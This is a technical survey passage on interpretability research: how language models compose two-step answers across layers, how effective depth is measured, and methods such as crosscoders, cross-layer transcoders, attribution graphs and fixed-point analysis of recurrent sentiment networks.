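Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model can reach the answer "Yoko Ono" by first working out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, or by guessing from an association between the song and Ono. The researchers therefore excluded questions that a model answered correctly with part of the first step missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

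They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe its own activations in words. It copies an activation into a second prompt, in place of the last item in a list of names and descriptions such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the model then continues the text by writing about John Lennon, the activation contained enough information to identify him.

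LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers. For the questions it answered correctly, the average results were:

| What becomes readable | Token | First layer, on average | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intermediate answer (John Lennon) | "Imagine" | 7.7 | 49% |
| The final answer (Yoko Ono) | "is" | 16.9 | 71% |
| An MLP update that favours the predicted word above all others | "is" | 33.1 | 68.5% |

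In between, information about the intermediate answer moves from "Imagine" to the last token. The layer numbers are averages over the questions where each reading succeeded, so they don't describe any single question exactly. They may also be too early, because Patchscopes runs the activation through the model again. Reading "John Lennon" at layer 8 could mean that the model had already identified him, or that the second run finished identifying him.

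Biran and colleagues explain wrong answers by suggesting that if the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second. They report that the intermediate answer appeared later when the model failed in four of the six models, with the largest delay, three layers, in LLaMA 3 8B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

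Back-patching is a better test of the explanation. It takes an activation from a later layer, inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue. A result that was computed too late can then pass through the layers it missed. At least one back-patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions where the model knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them.

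That figure counts a question as solved if any combination of layers works. A 40-layer model has 780 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, so some successes may be accidental. A method that had to choose one pair in advance would presumably solve fewer questions. Even so, the result suggests that the weights often contained the information the model needed, but in layers that had already run by the time the intermediate answer was available.

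### Do later layers build on earlier results?

Answering a two-step question requires using one result to compute another. In May 2025, Csordás and colleagues investigated how much of this happens in the upper half of language models' layers. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school mathematics problems.

One study began by measuring what each layer adds to the residual stream. The contributions are fairly large in the first half, drop sharply near the middle, and rise again in the last few layers. Their direction changes at the same point. In much of the first half, they tend to point against the existing stream, which suggests that layers are erasing information, while in the second half they tend to reinforce it. Direction is only a rough guide, because a layer that erases one thing while adding another would look like one that only erases.

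A layer-skipping experiment measured how much the layers depend on each other. Let u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) be what layer l adds to the stream, and u′(l) what it adds after the researchers skip an earlier layer. The effect on layer l is

change = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers' contributions considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Both affected the current prediction about equally. The layers in the second half therefore contribute to the prediction, but largely independently of each other.

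The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the upper half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The effect dropped abruptly between the lower and upper halves. Some gradual decline is inevitable, because a layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and higher layers have fewer layers above them. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token instead of computing results that the model can reuse for later ones.

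### Do harder inputs use more depth?

If a model solves a problem step by step within its layers, the later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. The last layer at which this affects the answer is the last at which the model still needs that token. In a calculation with several steps, a model working this way should need the numbers for later steps until deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in an arithmetic question stopped mattering at roughly the same depth, about the middle of the network.

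To compare many questions, they computed a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. With effects of 3, 2 and 1 at layers 1 to 3, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the effect of layer 3 rises to 5, it is 2.2. The score stayed flat over the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and over the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of linked facts. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small trend could have escaped notice.

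They also asked what deeper models do with their extra layers. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one for each pair of layers, to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B version. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because they tested only one pair of models and the part of the activations that the maps fail to predict could come from new computation.

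Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth predicted better performance across 132 models, even after they accounted for width. Qwen 3 32B is an exception in their results. Its early layers seem to work independently, and it starts combining information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40 of 64.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Computation gave way to refinement after a fairly stable share of the layers across model sizes. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers than the models they came from, so their better results probably come from writing more tokens. High-school competition problems didn't consistently require more depth than everyday language questions.

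However, the location of the boundary depends heavily on the measure. For Qwen2.5-32B on the everyday questions, the boundary is at 69% depth when measured by the direction of the layers' contributions, but at 97% when measured by the overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and in one case a measure placed the boundary at the second layer of a 28-layer model. A real difference between easy and hard questions would have to be large to distinguish it from this variation.

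### Stages of inference

The case for a division of labour between layers doesn't depend on every layer doing a new step of reasoning. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

1. Detokenization: the model combines tokens into larger units, such as words and names.
2. Feature engineering: it builds up more abstract features.
3. Prediction ensembling: it turns these features into candidates for the next token.
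4. Residual sharpening: it suppresses irrelevant features and settles the final prediction.

Enrique Queipo-de Llano and colleagues instead describe three stages, in which the model mixes information from the context, compresses it and then refines it. The compression stage resembles the drop in entropy that Skean and colleagues observed in Pythia's middle layers. Gupta and colleagues use the lens evidence discussed earlier to divide the process into early guesses and later refinements.

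These accounts agree with Csordás and colleagues that the last part of the network mostly refines a prediction. Biran and colleagues' results on two-step questions are also consistent with this. In all six models they tested, the final answer became readable, on average, at or before roughly the halfway point. The second step followed the first, but both usually happened in the part of the network where Csordás and colleagues found layers building on each other.

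Other evidence suggests that the second half of the network does more than refine. In the three-step calculation described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 reached its intermediate results one after another in the second half. Attribution graphs, which trace how features at one layer affect features at later ones, also contain multi-step paths. Csordás and colleagues respond that such mechanisms combine simple operations into one larger one. They know of no case in which a model uses the same high-level mechanism both to produce an answer directly and as a step in a longer computation.

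### A more controlled test in 2026

Curth and colleagues replied to both depth studies in April 2026. They argue that the earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. Their own test uses stories about families, where difficulty is the number of relations the model has to combine, from two to ten, and the answer is always a single token. They tested five model families, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

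With the logit lens, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for the easier stories. The earlier studies failed to find this pattern, although Curth and colleagues themselves call the evidence in pretrained models limited.

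Their patching results suggest a different kind of adaptation, in which the models start combining information sooner instead of continuing for longer. In longer stories, information about a relation generally left its original token at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier, which would give the model more layers to work on the answer. In stories with more varied relations, the information also left its original token earlier but did not reach the last token earlier. Each patching test used at most 30 stories. Longer stories also contain more text, which may account for part of the effect.

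Training on the task produced clearer results. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer emerged in later layers for harder stories, especially in larger models, and the models used much more of their depth to combine information. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the answer emerged at a similar depth regardless of difficulty, although patching still showed that harder stories involved more layers.

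Csordás and colleagues had found little change when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, but transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps. The architecture therefore does not force a model to use a fixed depth. A general language model may do so because it needs many of its layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. In the experiment by Curth and colleagues, the fully retrained models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in their training data. The models with small additions kept that ability and handled stories of up to 15 relations without losing accuracy.

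## How can features be followed from layer to layer?

Skipping and patching layers can show which layers a model's computation depends on, but not which concepts those layers represent. Sparse autoencoders can help, since each feature ideally matches one concept, but researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for every layer. Suppose feature 310 at layer 12 responds to mentions of Denmark. The autoencoder for layer 13 may also have a Denmark feature, but with a different number and, because of basis mismatch, a somewhat different direction. It may instead have several narrower features, or none. If each autoencoder has 16,000 features, there are 256 million possible pairs between the two layers, and training doesn't identify which ones match.

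The simplest way to follow features from layer to layer is to match them after training. More ambitious methods train a single dictionary for several layers, or train features to reproduce what later layers compute.

### Matching features after training

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat matching as a problem of reordering. They look for the permutation P that pairs each feature i at layer A with a feature P(i) at layer B so that the total squared distance between their decoder vectors is as small as possible:

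minimise Σᵢ ‖d(A,i) − d(B,P(i))‖²

This requires only the weights of the two autoencoders, so there is no need to run the model on any text.

Activations grow longer with depth, but decoder vectors usually all have length one, which complicates matching. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the autoencoders' thresholds, the values below which a coefficient counts as zero, reflect this growth. They therefore multiply each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divide the coefficient by the same number. With a threshold of 2, a coefficient of 6 on a vector of length 1 becomes a coefficient of 3 on a vector of length 2. The output stays the same, but the vectors now reflect the scale of their layer, and the matches improve.

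In tests on Gemma 2 2B, another language model compared written descriptions of the matched features. Matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed related for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched features had the same meaning. However, the early autoencoders also differ in how many features they activate per token, with averages from 59 to 141, so this result doesn't show that early features are short-lived. Autoencoders with more similar counts gave better results.

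In another test, they skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict its output. This did little harm from layer 10 onwards, but passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well. The result is therefore better evidence that neighbouring layers are similar than that the matches are accurate.

A permutation also gives every feature a partner, even one that has no counterpart in the other layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop this requirement. They take a feature in the residual stream after a layer and find its closest match, by cosine similarity, in the residual stream before the layer and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP:

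| Match in the earlier residual stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Poor | Carried over from the previous layer |
| Close | Close | Carried over and processed |
| Poor | Close | New at this layer |
| Poor | Poor | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer produces a "flow graph" of a feature's history. In Gemma 2 2B, the origins were most uncertain in the first six layers, and fewer new features appeared after layer 18. Laptev and colleagues also removed a feature's predecessor to see whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off much more often than removing a random choice from the five closest, so the similarity scores carry causal information.

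*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar case in Gemma-2-9B. A feature at layer 28 had close matches in the adjacent layers, and adding its direction earlier in the network steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. This is only weak evidence that the earlier layers use the same direction, because anything added to the residual stream at an earlier layer carries through to layer 28 by default.

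### Connections between dissimilar features

Matching by direction can miss a feature that arises from a combination of others. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 1, 1) and switches on when the three entries of an activation add up to more than 1.5. The residual stream already contains (1, 0, 0), and the MLP adds (0, 1, 0). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the new feature. Neither would switch it on alone, but their entries add up to 2, so together they do.

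Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They listed 262,735 combinations of an existing feature, an MLP feature and a resulting feature. For each one, they removed the MLP feature and measured the effect on the resulting feature. In 38,125 combinations, the resulting feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88% of these, both contributing features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the resulting feature.

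Still, when the MLP feature and the result had a similarity of at least 0.7, removing the MLP feature had a strong effect 70% of the time. A close match therefore often indicates a real connection, but a list of close matches misses some connections.

The 88% figure probably overstates how much is missing. Droste and colleagues ranked candidates by how much the two features predict together beyond what each predicts alone, which favours combinations. They also counted combinations rather than resulting features, so a feature with one close match can still appear in many dissimilar combinations. In Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, the figure was 54%.

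### Concept links in image models

Another option is to measure directly how much one layer's concepts influence another's. The Visual Concept Connectome, which Matthew Kowal, Richard Wildes and Konstantinos Derpanis introduced in 2024, does this for image models. It groups the activations at several layers into concepts, without a predefined list, and gives each concept a CAV. It then applies TCAV with a later layer's concept in place of the class. The strength of the link between two concepts is the share of images in which moving along the earlier concept's vector strengthens the later concept. If moving along "wheel" strengthens "car" in 45 of 50 images, the link has a strength of 0.9.

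Kowal's *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* describes the aim of this line of work as finding "structured pathways through which concepts propagate across layers". The links take much less computation than a dictionary for every layer. But the share ignores the size of each effect, so a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. The links into a concept also don't add up to its activation, so an analyst can't tell how much of that activation the graph leaves unexplained.

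### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one set of features for several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note. The encoder adds up readings from all the layers to get a single list of coefficients, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's activation:

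z = σ(Σₗ E(l)h(l) + b)

ĥ(l) = D(l)z

A crosscoder feature has one coefficient but a different direction at each layer, which solves basis mismatch. In the earlier example of a network that represents truth along (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 20, one feature could have both directions.

The original form of training minimises

loss = Σₗ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ z(i) Σₗ ‖d(i,l)‖

where d(i,l) is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l. The penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. It also discourages long decoder vectors at layers where the feature contributes little, so the lengths should indicate where each feature is present.

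This way of reading the lengths has a serious flaw. Suppose a single active feature should contribute an amount s at some layer. The crosscoder chooses a contribution c that minimises (s − c)² + λc, which gives

c = max(0, s − λ/2)

If λ is 1, a contribution of 3 shrinks to 2.5 and one of 0.4 shrinks to zero. A concept that is weak at layer 4 and strong at layer 5 would therefore seem to first appear at layer 5.

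The penalty can also split a persistent concept into two features. It adds the decoder lengths layer by layer, so one feature shared by two layers incurs exactly the same penalty as two separate features with the same directions.

Both problems also affect crosscoders that compare two models, or several checkpoints of one model. A feature that is weak before fine-tuning and strong afterwards could look new. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. Before treating a feature as new, an analyst can keep its coefficients fixed and refit the missing decoder vector without the penalty. If this clearly improves the reconstruction, the feature was already present in the model that seemed to lack it.

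Newer crosscoders often replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of data. This removes the pressure to shrink weak contributions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this rule and shows how much a crosscoder leaves unexplained, since it records which features are present but not how the MLPs combine them. In a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature at an MLP neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total size of the features' inputs. Keeping just that feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training with a new penalty on the other features raised this to 63% but made the reconstruction modestly worse. Ordinary crosscoder features therefore interact a great deal, and explaining a model's computation requires describing those interactions.

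### Cross-layer transcoders

Barez and colleagues explain that a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe what the MLP does rather than what an activation contains. A standard transcoder covers one layer, so a set of them has the same duplication problem as a set of SAEs.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the definition in *Circuit Tracing*. In this report's notation, it is

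z(l) = σ(E(l)h′(l))

ŷ(k) = Σ D(l→k)z(l), summed over all layers l ≤ k

Here h′(l) is the input to the MLP at layer l, ŷ(k) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer k, and D(l→k) is the decoder from layer l to layer k. Unlike a crosscoder feature, a CLT feature can't take input from later layers, so it can represent a step in a computation.

Suppose the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5 all respond to the word "Copenhagen" by writing (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three separate transcoders need three features:

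| Layer | MLP output | Separate transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 0) | Feature A, coefficient 1 | Feature A, coefficient 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | Feature B, coefficient 1 | Feature A again |
| 5 | (1, 1) | Feature C, coefficient 1 | Feature A again |

The CLT needs only one feature, with the three outputs as its decoder vectors. Its penalty encourages this. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector d and penalise tanh(c‖d‖z), where c is a constant. The lengths of the three vectors add up to 4.41, but the joined vector has a length of only √7, or 2.65. One feature is enough only if the three layers always respond in the same proportions. If layer 5 sometimes wrote nothing because of another word in the sentence, the CLT would need an additional feature.

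The drawback of a CLT is its size. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 entries. It has 16 encoders and 136 decoders, with about 20 billion weights in total, compared with roughly one billion in the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations took up about 4 terabytes even after compression.

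### From replacement model to attribution graph

If a CLT predicts the MLP outputs well, it can replace the MLPs, forming what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, used 88 of them per token on average, and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features used 235 per token and had an error of 21.7%.

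The replacement model predicted the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, limited to cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Agreement was still low for a model with a reconstruction error of 11.5%, because errors build up as each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers below.

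To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model:

1. They replace every MLP with the CLT's prediction.
2. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the prediction and the real MLP output, as a fixed error term.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run.

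The model now gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of any feature on a later one is linear. An attribution graph displays these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from source s to target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises per unit of it. If a feature receives 1.5 from one source, −0.4 from another and 0.2 from an error term, its input is 1.3. It becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

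A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Their default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### How a model completes an acronym

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". After grouping similar features by hand, they found three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position. These lead to a feature for saying "DAG", which promotes the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

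The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. They reversed the sign of the activations for one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter. As the graph predicted, reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for saying "DA" followed by another letter.

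"National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model has to avoid repeating its initial, which is already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to, an effect the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

Addition also shows why some computations need several steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. A single feature can't detect that two numbers add up to 5, because its input is one amount from the first number plus one from the second. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the inputs for the first two sums have the same combined total as the inputs for the last two. The model therefore needs intermediate features for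 particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which suggests that the model kept the approximate size and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. The interventions are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the paths combine.

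### Frozen attention and error terms

Freezing attention can remove the most important part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention selected this word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when the model chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to a feature that marks text after "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct.

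Error terms cause a different gap. They influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one example, a model refused a request to write password-stealing software, which had been disguised by scrambling the letters of some words. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

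Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity may matter. The companion study to *Circuit Tracing* found that features for known people and facts suppress a "can't answer" feature in Haiku. To explain an invented answer, an analyst has to look for that feature specifically and find out why it was off.

### When the transcoder skips a step

Shorter graphs are one of the main advantages of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For another prompt, the share of influence on the output that came from input tokens rather than error terms was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

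The CLT graph can also hide interactions between concepts, as it does for the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. These features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT replaces the path with features at layer 1, so its graph doesn't show this interaction. The replacement would be a useful simplification if the later layers only repeated and strengthened the Copenhagen concept.

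If the exchange also takes place in the original model, the CLT has learned a shortcut. Copenhagen predicts the later MLPs' outputs, so an early Copenhagen feature can produce them without the intermediate steps. The training loss doesn't penalise this, because it compares only the MLP outputs. The tuned lens had a similar problem when it predicted "red" without showing "Mars". The evidence for a shortcut isn't conclusive, because per-layer transcoders are also approximations and may have introduced steps that the original model doesn't take.

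Interventions give a more general measure of how closely the mechanisms agree. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement declined considerably over further layers, and larger CLTs did slightly worse. Connections between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than long paths, which are the main reason to build the graph.

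### Tracing languages and probe scores

An attribution graph can also explain a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) developed this version in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for cases where a model represents something that doesn't appear in its output. For example, a model might represent a quotation in a harassment report as toxic but continue with the word "removed". The researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token.

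For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. The contrast arises partly because the comparison leaves out the features that the graphs share. Removing the shared ones lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of cases. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the token 25% of the time. Still, the toxicity result shows that a graph for the output token can miss most of what a probe detects.

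Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used CLTs to study how models handle five languages. They gave each feature a score from 0, if active in only one language, to 1, if equally active in all five. In 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English, so the shared middle layers don't depend on English as a common language. Four-layer models didn't show this pattern.

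Separate dictionaries would also allow layer averages like these, but the attribution graphs showed how the features connect. A small set of late features for the output language draws on early features and on the input tokens. Harrasse and colleagues could suppress one language and substitute another by intervening on these late features.

### Replacing the layers of a vision transformer

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. The reconstructions were good, explaining 85% to 95% of the variance on average. The harder test was to put them into the model and let each layer work with the output of the replaced layers below. For the version with larger image patches, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was as follows:

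| Layers replaced, out of 0 to 11 | CLT, CLS token only | CLT, all tokens | Per-layer transcoders, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 10 to 11 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| 7 to 11 | 80.7% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| 3 to 11 | 80.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| 0 to 11 | 80.9% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing the late layers did not hurt accuracy, but replacing every layer lowered it by more than 11 percentage points. The CLT preserved accuracy no better than separate transcoders did, so its advantage here lies in the explanation. The drop in accuracy also depends on the model and the type of CLT. With smaller patches, the best CLT lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1% when it replaced every layer for all tokens.

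Success is easier to achieve with the CLS token, which gathers the information for the final answer, because the patch tokens still pass through the original MLPs. Attention therefore continues to supply the CLS token with accurate information about the image. Chatzoudis and colleagues propose another explanation. They measured how much each source layer contributes to a reconstruction and found that reconstructions of the CLS token draw on many layers, which should make them less sensitive to an error in any one layer. Patch tokens depend mostly on features from their own layer.

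They also tested these contribution scores at the final layer. Removing the source layer with the highest score lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers left it at 80.6%. The scores therefore identify the layers that matter for this last reconstruction, but they don't show that replacing the whole network preserves its computation.

### Transcoders for open language models

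Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance, and that about 80% of the influence on the output comes from the input tokens rather than error terms. The reconstruction is no better than in 2025, while the share of influence is higher than the 61% in the example above, but neither comparison measures progress directly because Ameisen and colleagues used different models and prompts. An attempt to train for a higher share of explained influence instead of better reconstruction gave unstable and noisy results.

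Some transcoder features correspond more clearly to parts of the original model than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match individual MLP neurons. In late layers, these features often accounted for around half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features represented many interpretable concepts that individual neurons don't, such as particular two-word phrases, but they varied more between training runs and agreed less with the MLP's own response to small changes in its input. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, its place in a graph may reflect the training run as much as the model.

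## How are recurrent, time-series and video models explained over time?

An explanation of a sequence model can describe how its internal state evolves or identify which inputs mattered and when. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) treats these as separate goals, the first being to find out how a model made a prediction and the second to find out why. They need different methods because neither a map of the network's internal dynamics nor a list of important words shows both how the network combined the words in a particular review and which of them mattered.

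### Trajectories and fixed points

Elman's word-by-word plots of a hidden state show the path the state took, but not where it would settle or how long a change to it would last. The same is true of later plots of the trajectory of a transformer's residual stream.

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed looking for fixed points, which are states that stay the same when the network receives no input. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive:

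1. Start from many hidden states that the network visits while reading real reviews.
2. Adjust each state h to minimise q = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N, where N is the number of entries in h.
3. Keep the states where q falls below a tiny threshold, here 10⁻⁸.
4. Near each fixed point h*, approximate the network by a linear rule:

Δh(t) = J₁ Δh(t−1) + J₂ x(t)

Here Δh is the displacement from h*, and J₁ and J₂ contain the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input. The eigenvalues of J₁ indicate how long the network retains information. Each token multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue λ, so the displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size after 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. That is about 1,000 tokens if λ is 0.999, but fewer than 10 if λ is 0.9.

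### A network that counts positive and negative words

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden states. The network's roughly 500 fixed points lay close to a single curve, with positive predictions towards one end and negative towards the other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this a line attractor. The state returns quickly to the line if pushed off it, but keeps its position along the line.

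Suppose "delicious" moves the state by +2, "mediocre" moves it by −1, and neutral words leave it where it is:

| Words read | Position on the line |
|---|---|
| The food was | 0 |
| delicious | 2 |
| but the service was | 2 |
| mediocre | 1 |

The state ends on the positive side, so the network predicts a positive review. In the real LSTM, the slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. By the end of a review of that length, a push of 2 at the start would shrink to about 1.7 with λ at 0.999 and 0.3 with λ at 0.99.

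Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same mechanism in four recurrent architectures trained on three datasets, and concluded that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. Their accuracy figures support this. On IMDB film reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, slightly better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp, the best recurrent network scored 95.8% and the simple classifier 93.4%, so that network may also have used some word order, for example in "not bad".

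The line works better as a description of the mechanism than as a replacement for the network. The linear rules predicted the next state with an error of around 10%, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied word order by training a GRU on an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The GRU again had a line attractor, but it also had directions associated with the two modifiers, along which activity faded quickly. The network could therefore retain "not" for a few words and its running total for much longer.

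According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), earlier work found that N classes give an attractor with N−1 dimensions. The attractor is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

### The Koopman approach

Fixed-point analysis uses a different linear rule near each fixed point. Naiman and Azencot instead fit a single rule to all the hidden states. They build on a 1931 result by Bernard Koopman, who showed that a linear operator can describe a nonlinear system exactly if it acts on functions of the system's state. The exact operator generally has infinitely many dimensions, so they approximate it with a matrix C:

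1. Record the hidden states for a batch of inputs.
2. Express them in terms of their principal components, which gives H(t) for each time step.
3. Find the C that minimises Σ ‖H(t)C − H(t+1)‖² over all steps.
4. Split C into eigenvectors, which are patterns that evolve independently of each other.

For their GRU, trained on film reviews, C had four eigenvalues with a magnitude above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and a pair at about 0.994. Naiman and Azencot contrast this with the single dominant direction in the earlier work. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found other slow directions but chose to study only the slowest, so the two findings differ less than this contrast suggests. By the same measure, the eigenvalues of 0.9965 and 0.994 correspond to memories of about 285 and 170 tokens.

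Two of the four patterns highlighted positive words such as "amazing", and the other two highlighted negative words such as "mess". Another pattern responded to phrases such as "not bad". The highlighting missed "good" in one positive review. Naiman and Azencot also passed each pair's share of the hidden state to the output layer. One pair's share produced the same sentiment for all 64 reviews in the batch, and the other's produced the opposite sentiment. This shows which way each pair pushes the prediction, but it doesn't show that the pairs count words.

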